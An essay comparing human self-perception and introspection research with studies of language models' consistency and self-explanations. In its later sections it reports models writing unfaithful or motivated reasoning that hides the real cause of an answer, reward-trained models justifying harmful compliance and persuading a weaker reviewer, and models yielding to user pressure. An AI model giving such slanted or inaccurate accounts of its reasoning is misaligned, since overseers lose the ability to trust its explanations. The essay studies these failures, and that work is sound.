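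In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they never attributed sentience to GPT-4o and that new data "invalidate" the evidence against them. Settling the dispute would require data from varying authorship and choice together. The most informative experiment would use the same essays throughout, label them as the model's or the user's, and describe the writer as willing or as following orders. If only the content matters, all four combinations should have the same effect. If the model is drawing conclusions about itself, choice should matter much more when the essay is labeled as the model's than when it is labeled as the user's. If choice matters equally under both labels, the model is responding to something else in the wording.

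### Whether choice matters in people

The largest human experiment on sensitivity to choice did not find it, though Lehr and colleagues treat it as a hallmark of the human process. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most had to write arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees at their own university.

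In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded each student that taking part was voluntary, waited for them to agree aloud and gave them a form to sign. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told students to begin. A third group freely agreed to suggest topics for future university committees, a task unrelated to fees.

Afterwards the students rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 9. The average was 2.60 with high choice and 2.66 with low choice, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In standard deviations it was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so any effect in the predicted direction was probably very small. The 1983 experiment on which this one was modeled had reported an effect of 2.40, with ten people in each group. However, the students who argued for the policy did end up less opposed to it than those who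 wrote about other topics.

Critics replied that the low-choice students hadn't felt forced. When asked how free they had been to decline, these students averaged 4.44 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.50 in the high-choice group. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that people who feel moderately free may also experience dissonance, which would hide the effect of choice. Pauer, Linne and Erb added that studies now routinely tell participants they are free to refuse. They reanalysed the data and found that, among the students who wrote for the unpopular policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

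In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) responded for the replication team, comparing their results with 61 earlier studies that reported how free people felt. In nine of these, the low-choice group had felt freer than the replication's low-choice group, and the researchers had still found support for dissonance theory. The team also pointed out that the reanalysis was exploratory and found only a correlation. For instance, students with strong opinions may have felt less free to argue the other side and also been less likely to change their minds. In the group that wrote on neutral topics, those who felt freer showed less attitude change, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

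Sleegers and colleagues found that most earlier experiments of this type had fewer than 25 people per condition, which makes their estimates unreliable, but they do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory. The critics may be right that a stricter order would bring back the effect of choice, and a large experiment could test that. Until one does, the human half of Lehr and colleagues' comparison is in doubt. GPT-4o behaved as psychology textbooks say people behave, whereas several thousand students did not. Because GPT-4o was probably trained on such textbooks, its behavior is not strong evidence that it shares a process with people.

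Both the students and GPT-4o moved towards the position they had argued for, whether or not they had a choice. In people, this may be ordinary persuasion, since anyone who has to list arguments for higher fees will have those arguments in mind when they give their opinion. Researchers borrowed the essay task from the study of persuasion.

### Hiding a one-letter answer

Essays are a poor way to isolate the effect of authorship because their arguments and tone can sway a reader whoever wrote them. A one-letter answer to a factual question contains no arguments, so if it influences a later answer, that is probably because someone gave it.

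Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or contained no answer. The conversation showed Gemma's first answer in half the runs and "xx" in its place in the other half.

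Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most changes came after opposing advice. Gemma accepted that advice 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible.

The cleanest comparison comes from the runs in which the adviser gave no answer, because then Gemma had learned nothing new. With its first answer visible, it never changed its mind. With the answer hidden, it changed about 12% of the time. (This figure follows from the averages. The three kinds of advice were equally common and Gemma hardly ever changed an answer the adviser agreed with, so the remaining rate is about 3 × 32.5 − 85.0 = 12.5%.)

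Sampling probably accounts for most of those 12%, since the temperature was 1. Once Gemma could see its first answer, it never changed it, however that answer had come about. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gemma was not blindly copying the letter it saw. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task that Gemma always gets right, deciding which of two numbers is even. When they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct answer in place. It still left about a quarter of the obvious errors uncorrected, and advice in favour of the wrong number may explain some of those.

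Another possibility is that models rely more on their context than on what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This difference is not significant, and seeing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it.

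Gemma's own earlier answer influenced it, but another model's answer did not. This is good evidence that models meaningfully distinguish their own text from others'. A careful reasoner would do the reverse. Another model's answer is new evidence, since that model may have information Gemma lacks. Gemma's own answer came from the same weights it was about to use again, so it added nothing new.

The two sets of results are compatible. Cummins and colleagues found that an essay's content affects the ratings under any label, and this effect is so large that any effect of the label would be hard to see. A single letter has almost no content, so the label makes the difference. The tasks also differed, since one asked for an opinion and the other for a fact.

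Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a drive for self-consistency, and also suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that led to it. The second idea is close to Bem's. Someone who finds an old note in her handwriting with the answer b may well conclude that she had a good reason for it at the time. That inference is sensible for people, who forget their reasons, but less so for a model whose fixed weights hold the same information about the city both times.

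Gemma may instead have learned a habit of conversation. In most dialogue, a speaker who has just given an answer stands by it unless something new comes up, and a model trained on dialogue will tend to do the same. Telling the model that someone else gave the answer removes the expectation of consistency. This explanation fits the results equally well without assuming a drive or an inference.

In *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (2018), Hagège, Chammat and colleagues found that how much a choice changed people's later preferences depended on whether they had read quotations praising consistency or inconsistency. Researchers could also give these quotations to a model whose context includes its earlier answer. The results would need careful interpretation, because the model might simply treat a quotation praising consistency as an instruction.

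### False records of a choice

If people judge their attitudes from what they believe they did, a false record of what they did should mislead them. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which they preferred. They then secretly swapped the pictures and asked people to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases they explained, often confidently and in detail, why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers named this choice blindness.

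People are harder to fool about opinions that matter to them. In a survey of moral and political attitudes, they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals made to their answers. But a false record of what they chose or said can have lasting effects. In later experiments, people went on to favour faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. This is some of the best evidence for self-perception in people, because they drew conclusions from behaviour that had never happened.

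Companies train chatbots using people's comparisons of AI-written responses, and Wu tested whether the same trick works on people making these comparisons. He recruited 50 people online and had each judge 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. They objected in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

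In one pair of responses about why people call Lucifer the morning star, a participant chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The figure of 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said they had not picked that response. Paid online workers may have little reason to complain about what looks like a technical fault, and nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the reasons people gave fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered it without noticing that the page showed a different one. The participants may also have had weak preferences to begin with, since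 their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

To test models, Wu replaced the secret swap with a conversation. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. The next message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response better. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

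The two tests are too different to show that most models know their own choices better than people do. When the user claimed that a model had preferred A, the model's original choice was still in the context, in words such as "Choice: B". The people had only their memory, and the page showed neither the label of the response nor the alternative. A closer human equivalent would be to leave a participant's signed answer sheet on the desk and then misquote it.

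Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only a letter, without reasons. Four of the fifteen models then accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six rejected nearly all the false claims with or without their reasons. Wu concludes that detection depends on shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring.

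That conclusion is too strong for a result in four models. The contrast is also doubtful, because a model's only access to what it said earlier is through the text in its context. Monitoring its past choices would mean checking that text.

DeepSeek-R1 could still see the letter it had chosen when it accepted the false claim, so losing the record can't be the explanation. Two other explanations seem more likely. Reasons for A are easier to write when there are no written reasons for B to contradict them. The model may also have been going along with the user. In another condition, the user correctly named the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, and the median rate of giving in was 91.4% among the 13 models with usable data. Wu treats this as a separate weakness, since many models that corrected a user's calmly stated mistake gave way under pressure. But agreeing with a polite user who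 has the facts wrong could be a milder form of the same weakness.

The models also accepted false claims more often when their preference was weak. Similarly, people notice swaps more often when they care about the subject. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it agreed with the human label in the dataset and weak if it didn't. A model can assign a high probability to an answer that disagrees with the label, so its own answer probabilities would be a better measure.

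In a real equivalent of Johansson's trick, the experimenter would change "Choice: B" to "Choice: A" in the model's own part of the conversation and then ask for its reasons. If the model had given only a letter, nothing in the context could reveal the change, because the context would look exactly as it would if the model had chosen A. Failing to notice the change would therefore not be blindness in any interesting sense. If the model had also given reasons and the experimenter left them in place, they would conflict with the altered choice, and the model could notice the mismatch.

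Kumaran and colleagues came close to this when they replaced Gemma's correct answers about even numbers with wrong ones. Gemma usually changed the wrong answer, but it could do that by solving the problem again, without detecting that someone had altered the record. Preference questions would be a harder test because they have no correct answer for the model to return to. If the model later favoured the response marked as its own choice in the altered record, and did so less when that response was marked as another model's choice, the result would match the lasting effect Johansson and colleagues found in people.

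### What remains of self-perception

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, one candidate for the internal cues in Bem's theory is the probability Gemma assigned to its answer before it saw any record of it. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser was silent, Gemma changed its answer steadily less often as this initial confidence rose. When the answer was visible, Gemma never changed it, whatever its initial confidence. Seeing the answer therefore made the most difference when Gemma had been least confident, as Bem's theory predicts when internal cues are weak.

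As with the order of options, almost any influence would produce that pattern. A better test would measure the visible answer's effect in log-odds, as Buchanan and Foster did. If the effect is the same at every level of confidence, it is a constant bias that shows up in close calls. If the effect is larger when the model is unsure, the model is giving its own behaviour extra weight because it has little else to go on, which is the distinctive part of Bem's theory.

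Models can carry out the inference when someone spells it out for them. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) built simulated participants from Gemma 2 and gave each a set sequence of questions to answer before acting. The version based on Bem's theory answered three questions about its own behaviour. The version based on Festinger's listed its attitudes, beliefs and actions, looked for conflicts, and chose a way to resolve any that seemed important. A third version, based on the psychologist Elliot Aronson's theory, looked only for conflicts with its view of itself as a good and competent person.

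All three reproduced the classic results in simulations of three experiments, including Brehm's appliance experiment and Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment. Gemma 2 without any of these sequences showed no attitude change in any of the experiments.

Since three different procedures led to the same behaviour, we can't infer from a human-looking shift in a model's attitudes which procedure produced it, or whether there was one. The simulations also can't show which theory is right about people, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios by hand until the expected results appeared. In an early version, for instance, they started every participant in the same café, which created conflicts unrelated to the experiment. Plain Gemma 2's failure is more informative because it suggests that the shift GPT-4o showed after its essays doesn't occur in every model in every dissonance experiment,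 although the models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

The simulations also suggest where to look for self-perception in ordinary models. A model that reasons before it answers might write that it praised Putin in its earlier essay and so presumably thinks well of him. Researchers could delete that sentence, or change it to say that the user wrote the essay, and see whether the model's rating of Putin changes. If it does, the inference helped produce the rating. A model that answers at once could make the same inference in its activations, where it would be much harder to find.

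For now, the evidence that a model's own words have a special influence on it comes mainly from Kumaran and colleagues' relabelling experiment, which used questions of fact. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also reluctant to change answers they could see, so the reluctance itself is not limited to Gemma. Whether it reflects an inference or a habit of conversation, a model in a long interview will tend to stand by earlier answers that stay in view, including those that a fresh sample would have reversed. An interviewer who relies on this consistency will overestimate how firm the model's opinions are. Asking again with the first answer hidden gives a better measure.

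## Learning from human explanations

Hiding a model's first answer helps to show how firm that answer is, but not why the model gave it. Models explain themselves fluently when asked, and so do people, but psychologists have argued for nearly fifty years about how far people's explanations can be trusted.

### The stocking experiment

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In its best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

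In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the related answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

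Nisbett and Wilson think that such explanations come from shared theories about what causes what. Someone explains that she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there, since that is why people generally enjoy parties. She may use private information only to check that her worst enemies weren't there. If they are right, outsiders who know only the circumstances should give the same explanations.

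Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file. They varied whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her in four ways and said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who saw no file, said how such factors would influence them. The table gives the correlations.

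| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence. But the observers, who hadn't rated anyone, were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. They accept that people have private knowledge, for instance of what they feel, intend or are paying attention to, but claim that people mistake this for knowledge of how they reached a judgment.

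### Whether the shoppers were wrong

*Unconscious influences on decision making*, by Newell and Shanks, repeats an argument in the shoppers' defense, that they did not base their choice on position. Shoppers tend to look at such a display from left to right. Suppose they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the new pair unless it is worse. If the stockings are identical, they will always choose the right-most pair, even though they have been judging quality throughout. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing four apartments from Monday to Thursday and taking the last. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

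This is a reasonable defence of what the shoppers said about their method, though nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs this way. But a shopper who praised the right-most pair for its quality was still wrong about the stockings, and would presumably have praised another pair if it had been on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experimenters asked people about the causes of their decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself.

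Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

The comparison with observers has problems too, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls it confounded. Two people can give the same answer because one introspected and the other guessed well. Each reader in the applicant experiment also saw only one file, so the "actual effects" are differences between group averages. A reader who was put off by the coffee and said so would count as mistaken if most readers didn't mind it. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the original statistical tests were inappropriate, and found clear evidence that readers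 had some access to their own thought processes.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better test. People made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy, but they were still less accurate than the participants. These results count against Nisbett and Wilson. They also count against self-perception as a full account of what people know about their choices, because the observers could draw inferences from the same behaviour.

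I don't think these results contradict the stocking experiment, because people deliberately weigh the size of a home but not the position of a pair of stockings. Their accounts seem fairly reliable about considerations they weigh deliberately and poor about influences that would never occur to them.

### Why a model would sound the same either way

Nisbett and Wilson's observers needed only a description of the situation and a stock of ideas about why people do things, and a language model has both. Its training text includes vast numbers of people explaining why they bought something, voted for someone or got divorced, and it learns to predict such text well. A remark about the knit is far more likely to follow the words "I chose these stockings because" than a remark about where the stockings lay on the table. So a model can produce the shoppers' explanation without having compared any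 stockings.

Even a model that could read the causes of its answers in its own activations would have learned human habits of explanation. We should therefore expect humanlike explanations whether or not a model has any access to its processing, and whether or not that processing resembles a person's.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would give a humanlike explanation 95% of the time if it had reached its answer by a humanlike process, and 90% of the time if it had only learned how people talk. Hearing such an explanation multiplies the odds of a humanlike process by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 51%. Such weak evidence matters little when a person gives the explanation, because we have other grounds, including the similarity of our brains, for thinking that other people's minds work much like ours.

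In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary. The character isn't introspecting, though the diary may read like introspection, and a reader can't tell from the diary what the author was thinking.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran something close to a stocking experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A), then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. In other runs, the user hinted at a wrong answer, with similar results. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed one of these biases, and only one mentioned the bias. Newell and Shanks's defence of the shoppers doesn't apply here, since no sensible rule for comparing the options would favour (A) because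 it had been correct in other questions.

### Effects that models may have read about

A model's training text also contains psychology papers, textbooks and many blog posts about them. A model might therefore show a published effect because its training text describes that effect in people. This problem is separate from borrowed explanations because it concerns the model's behaviour and would arise even if nobody asked the model for a reason.

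Yechiam and Tarabeih showed that putting an abstract in a model's context can change the model's choices to match the finding the abstract describes. Testing whether a paper in the training data has had the same effect is harder, because researchers can't easily remove the paper from a finished model and repeat the experiment. But they can choose experiments in which a model that had learned from the literature would behave differently from one that shared the human process.

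One way to test whether a model is repeating a published result is to alter the materials so that the result no longer follows. Suppose the right-most of four pairs of stockings has a small hole. A shopper who compares each pair with the one before will reject it and take the third pair. A model that has only learned that people choose the right-most pair will still choose it. Just replacing the stockings with jars of honey is a weaker test, because a model can apply a textbook finding to new objects.

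Sun and colleagues varied prices and qualities in their shopping experiment for a similar reason. A model also doesn't always reproduce an effect described in its training data. The wording effects that Tjuatja and colleagues tested are well known in survey research, but no model reproduced all of them.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how people would respond in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 in the experiments whose results could not have been in its training data. This accuracy on unpublished experiments is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't recalling specific results, but much weaker evidence that it shares the process behind people's responses. It could have drawn on general knowledge of how people respond to such questions without being subject to the same influences.

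Effects that fail to replicate in people should be the best test of whether a model learned from human explanations, because textbooks describe these effects even though people don't show them. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice in the essay experiments may be an example, since the multilab replication didn't find that effect in people, though critics dispute whether the replication tested it fairly.

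However, when Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou reran 156 published psychology experiments on three models, the models showed a significant effect in most of the cases where the original study had found none. The models can't have copied those effects from the original papers. One possible reason is that a model's answers vary much less than those of a group of people, so even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. Another is that the materials reveal what the experimenter hoped to find. An effect that appears in models but not in people could have either cause, so it doesn't prove that the models learned it from a textbook. It would help to compare it with effects of the same size that nobody has ever proposed.

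### Reasons that follow the reward

After learning to predict text, most models go through further training that rewards some responses over others. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how this affects a model's reasoning. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to each favour one kind of answer. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests, and the others learned to recommend risky options, safe options, immediate rewards or delayed ones. For each request, the model wrote 16 responses, including its reasoning, and training pushed it towards the best-scoring response and away from the worst. The scores depended on the answer and the format, not on the quality of the reasoning.

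Howe and Carroll then added a list of principles to the prompt that called for the opposite behaviour. The more training the models had received, the less they followed the principles. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the models' reasoning and increasingly judged it to be motivated, meaning that it worked towards a predetermined conclusion. In one case, a model reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

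The copies trained on risky and on safe options started out identical, and each came to argue for whatever its training had rewarded. Comparing the two shows that the rewards account for the difference between them. If we had seen only one copy, we might have taken its arguments about risk as the source of its recommendations.

The arguments also persuaded an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. It often recognised that an answer broke the principles when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This became more common as training went on. Gemini was persuaded much less often, in at most two of about 60 responses.

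Howe and Carroll's prompt probably exaggerated the effect. In the four settings about risk and delay, they told the model to state its preferred option first, then to explain how each principle supported that choice and how the choice "actually fulfills" any principle it seemed to break. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between communicating one's reasoning and justifying a position, and Howe and Carroll's prompt asked for justification. When they told the models to follow the principles strictly, the models obeyed more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once and on a single small model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

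Motivated reasoning differs from confabulation because, as Howe and Carroll point out, a slanted argument may accurately record how the model reached its answer. A test that deletes or edits the reasoning could show that the answer depended on it even if the argument was slanted.

Training also affects how models describe themselves. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 open-weight models a questionnaire of 48 statements, each in a fresh context. One group of statements describes a pleasant inner life, with warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, and the other covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. For 67 of the models, they could compare a version trained only to predict text with one that had also gone through later training.

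Agreement with the pleasant statements rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plisiecki and colleagues call this persona installation. Agreement with the other group changed little on average (+0.04), but changes in individual models ranged from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.41. Larger models tended to agree less after the later training, but not before it. Plisiecki and colleagues call the second process attribution gating, because a model can deny a state in itself and still readily ascribe it to others. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter that agreed least scored 0.19 on the distress statements when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person.

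Some of the 0.20 rise may be due to differences in how the models were tested. The untrained versions can't hold a chat, so the software forced them to reply with a number, while the trained versions answered in their usual format. The link with size emerged only during the analysis and needs to be confirmed on new models.

These statements are self-descriptions, not reasons for choices, so the study doesn't show directly that training changes a model's reasons. But a model that has learned not to claim fear will not give fear as its reason for anything, whatever produced its answer. The questionnaire results also show why consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Models' scores correlated 0.93 with their scores eight months earlier, as we would expect if training had made their self-descriptions stable, whether or not they were true.

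### Evidence that models have some access

None of this shows that models can't report on their own processing, and several experiments suggest that they sometimes can.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character. They also trained a second model to predict the first one's responses, using many examples of its behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was correct about 32% of the time. When the researchers changed how a model behaved, its predictions changed to match.

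This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard, but only for simple features of short answers, and the advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Zeng and colleagues later found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. The result also concerns what a model would say, not why it would say it. A model might predict its answer by starting to work it out, much as a person can predict their answer to a sum by doing it. That would give the model privileged access to the answer, but perhaps not to the process that produced it.

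Reports of decision weights come closer to reasons. *Worth the Weight* had 436 people and several models choose between homes that varied on six attributes, then report how much each attribute had counted. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. Three newer models (ChatGPT 5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were at least as accurate as people. But a model that weighs the attributes much as people do could score well by reporting what people generally care about.

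Dillon Plunkett and colleagues removed that possibility by giving the models arbitrary preferences. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things like flats and loans according to randomly generated weights, so the models couldn't use common sense to guess how much natural light counted against quiet. The training examples contained only choices, not the weights. The models' reports still correlated with their actual weights at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after further training in accurate reporting. That training also improved their reports about choices where the researchers hadn't given them any preferences.

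This is the best evidence so far that a model can report what drives its choices. The researchers caution that the training that instilled a preference may also have taught the model a fact about that preference, which it could repeat without drawing on the process that makes the choice. They also think the improvement probably doesn't extend much beyond the kinds of task they used.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct approach in 2025. He used steering to add a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude's activations during a conversation. He then asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Claude couldn't work out the concept from the text of the conversation. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported an injection when there had been none.

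In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. So its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. But the reason was a confabulation, since Lindsey had put the word there.

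Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on open-weight models in 2026. They found that the models could often detect that something had happened but not identify the concept, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's picture fairly well, since the models would be giving a stock description of a real internal event. A useful follow-up would be to inject one concept while the conversation hints at another and see which one the model reports.

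Zakharova objects to a different kind of experiment, in which a model estimates its own sampling temperature. The model may be inferring the temperature from the text it has already written, and anyone else could make the same inference from that text. Lindsey's design avoids this objection. It doesn't answer Zakharova's more basic argument, that a language model has no persisting subject that could introspect, but a report can be informative without one, as a fuel gauge's reading is.

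### When a model's reasons are evidence

Suppose a model recommends a flat and says the low rent was the deciding factor. We can check this by raising only the rent and asking again in fresh contexts, enough times to allow for sampling. If the recommendation changes, the explanation was correct. But another model, shown the same flats and the same recommendation, might well have given the same explanation. If so, the explanation is still true, but we learn nothing from the fact that it came from the model that made the recommendation.

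The model's own account of its choices adds evidence when it is more accurate than an outsider's. The outsider should be a strong one, ideally another copy of the model that is given the questions and answers and treats them as coming from elsewhere. The comparison is most useful when the real cause of a choice is unusual. For example, if a model reports giving a lot of weight to which floor a flat is on, and experiments confirm that it does, shared theories about what people want from a flat are unlikely to explain the report.

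We learn much less from what an explanation leaves out. Models' explanations, like shoppers', rarely mention the order of the options or a pattern in earlier answers, so leaving these out is no reason to think they had no effect. The only way to find out is to vary them and see whether the choices change.

How the model learned to give the account also matters. If training has rewarded a particular conclusion, or discouraged certain claims about itself, the model's reasons may reflect that training. Training can also make these accounts more accurate, as Plunkett and colleagues showed when they trained models on correct reports of their weights. Reports from a model trained this way deserve trust on the kinds of decision where someone has checked them.
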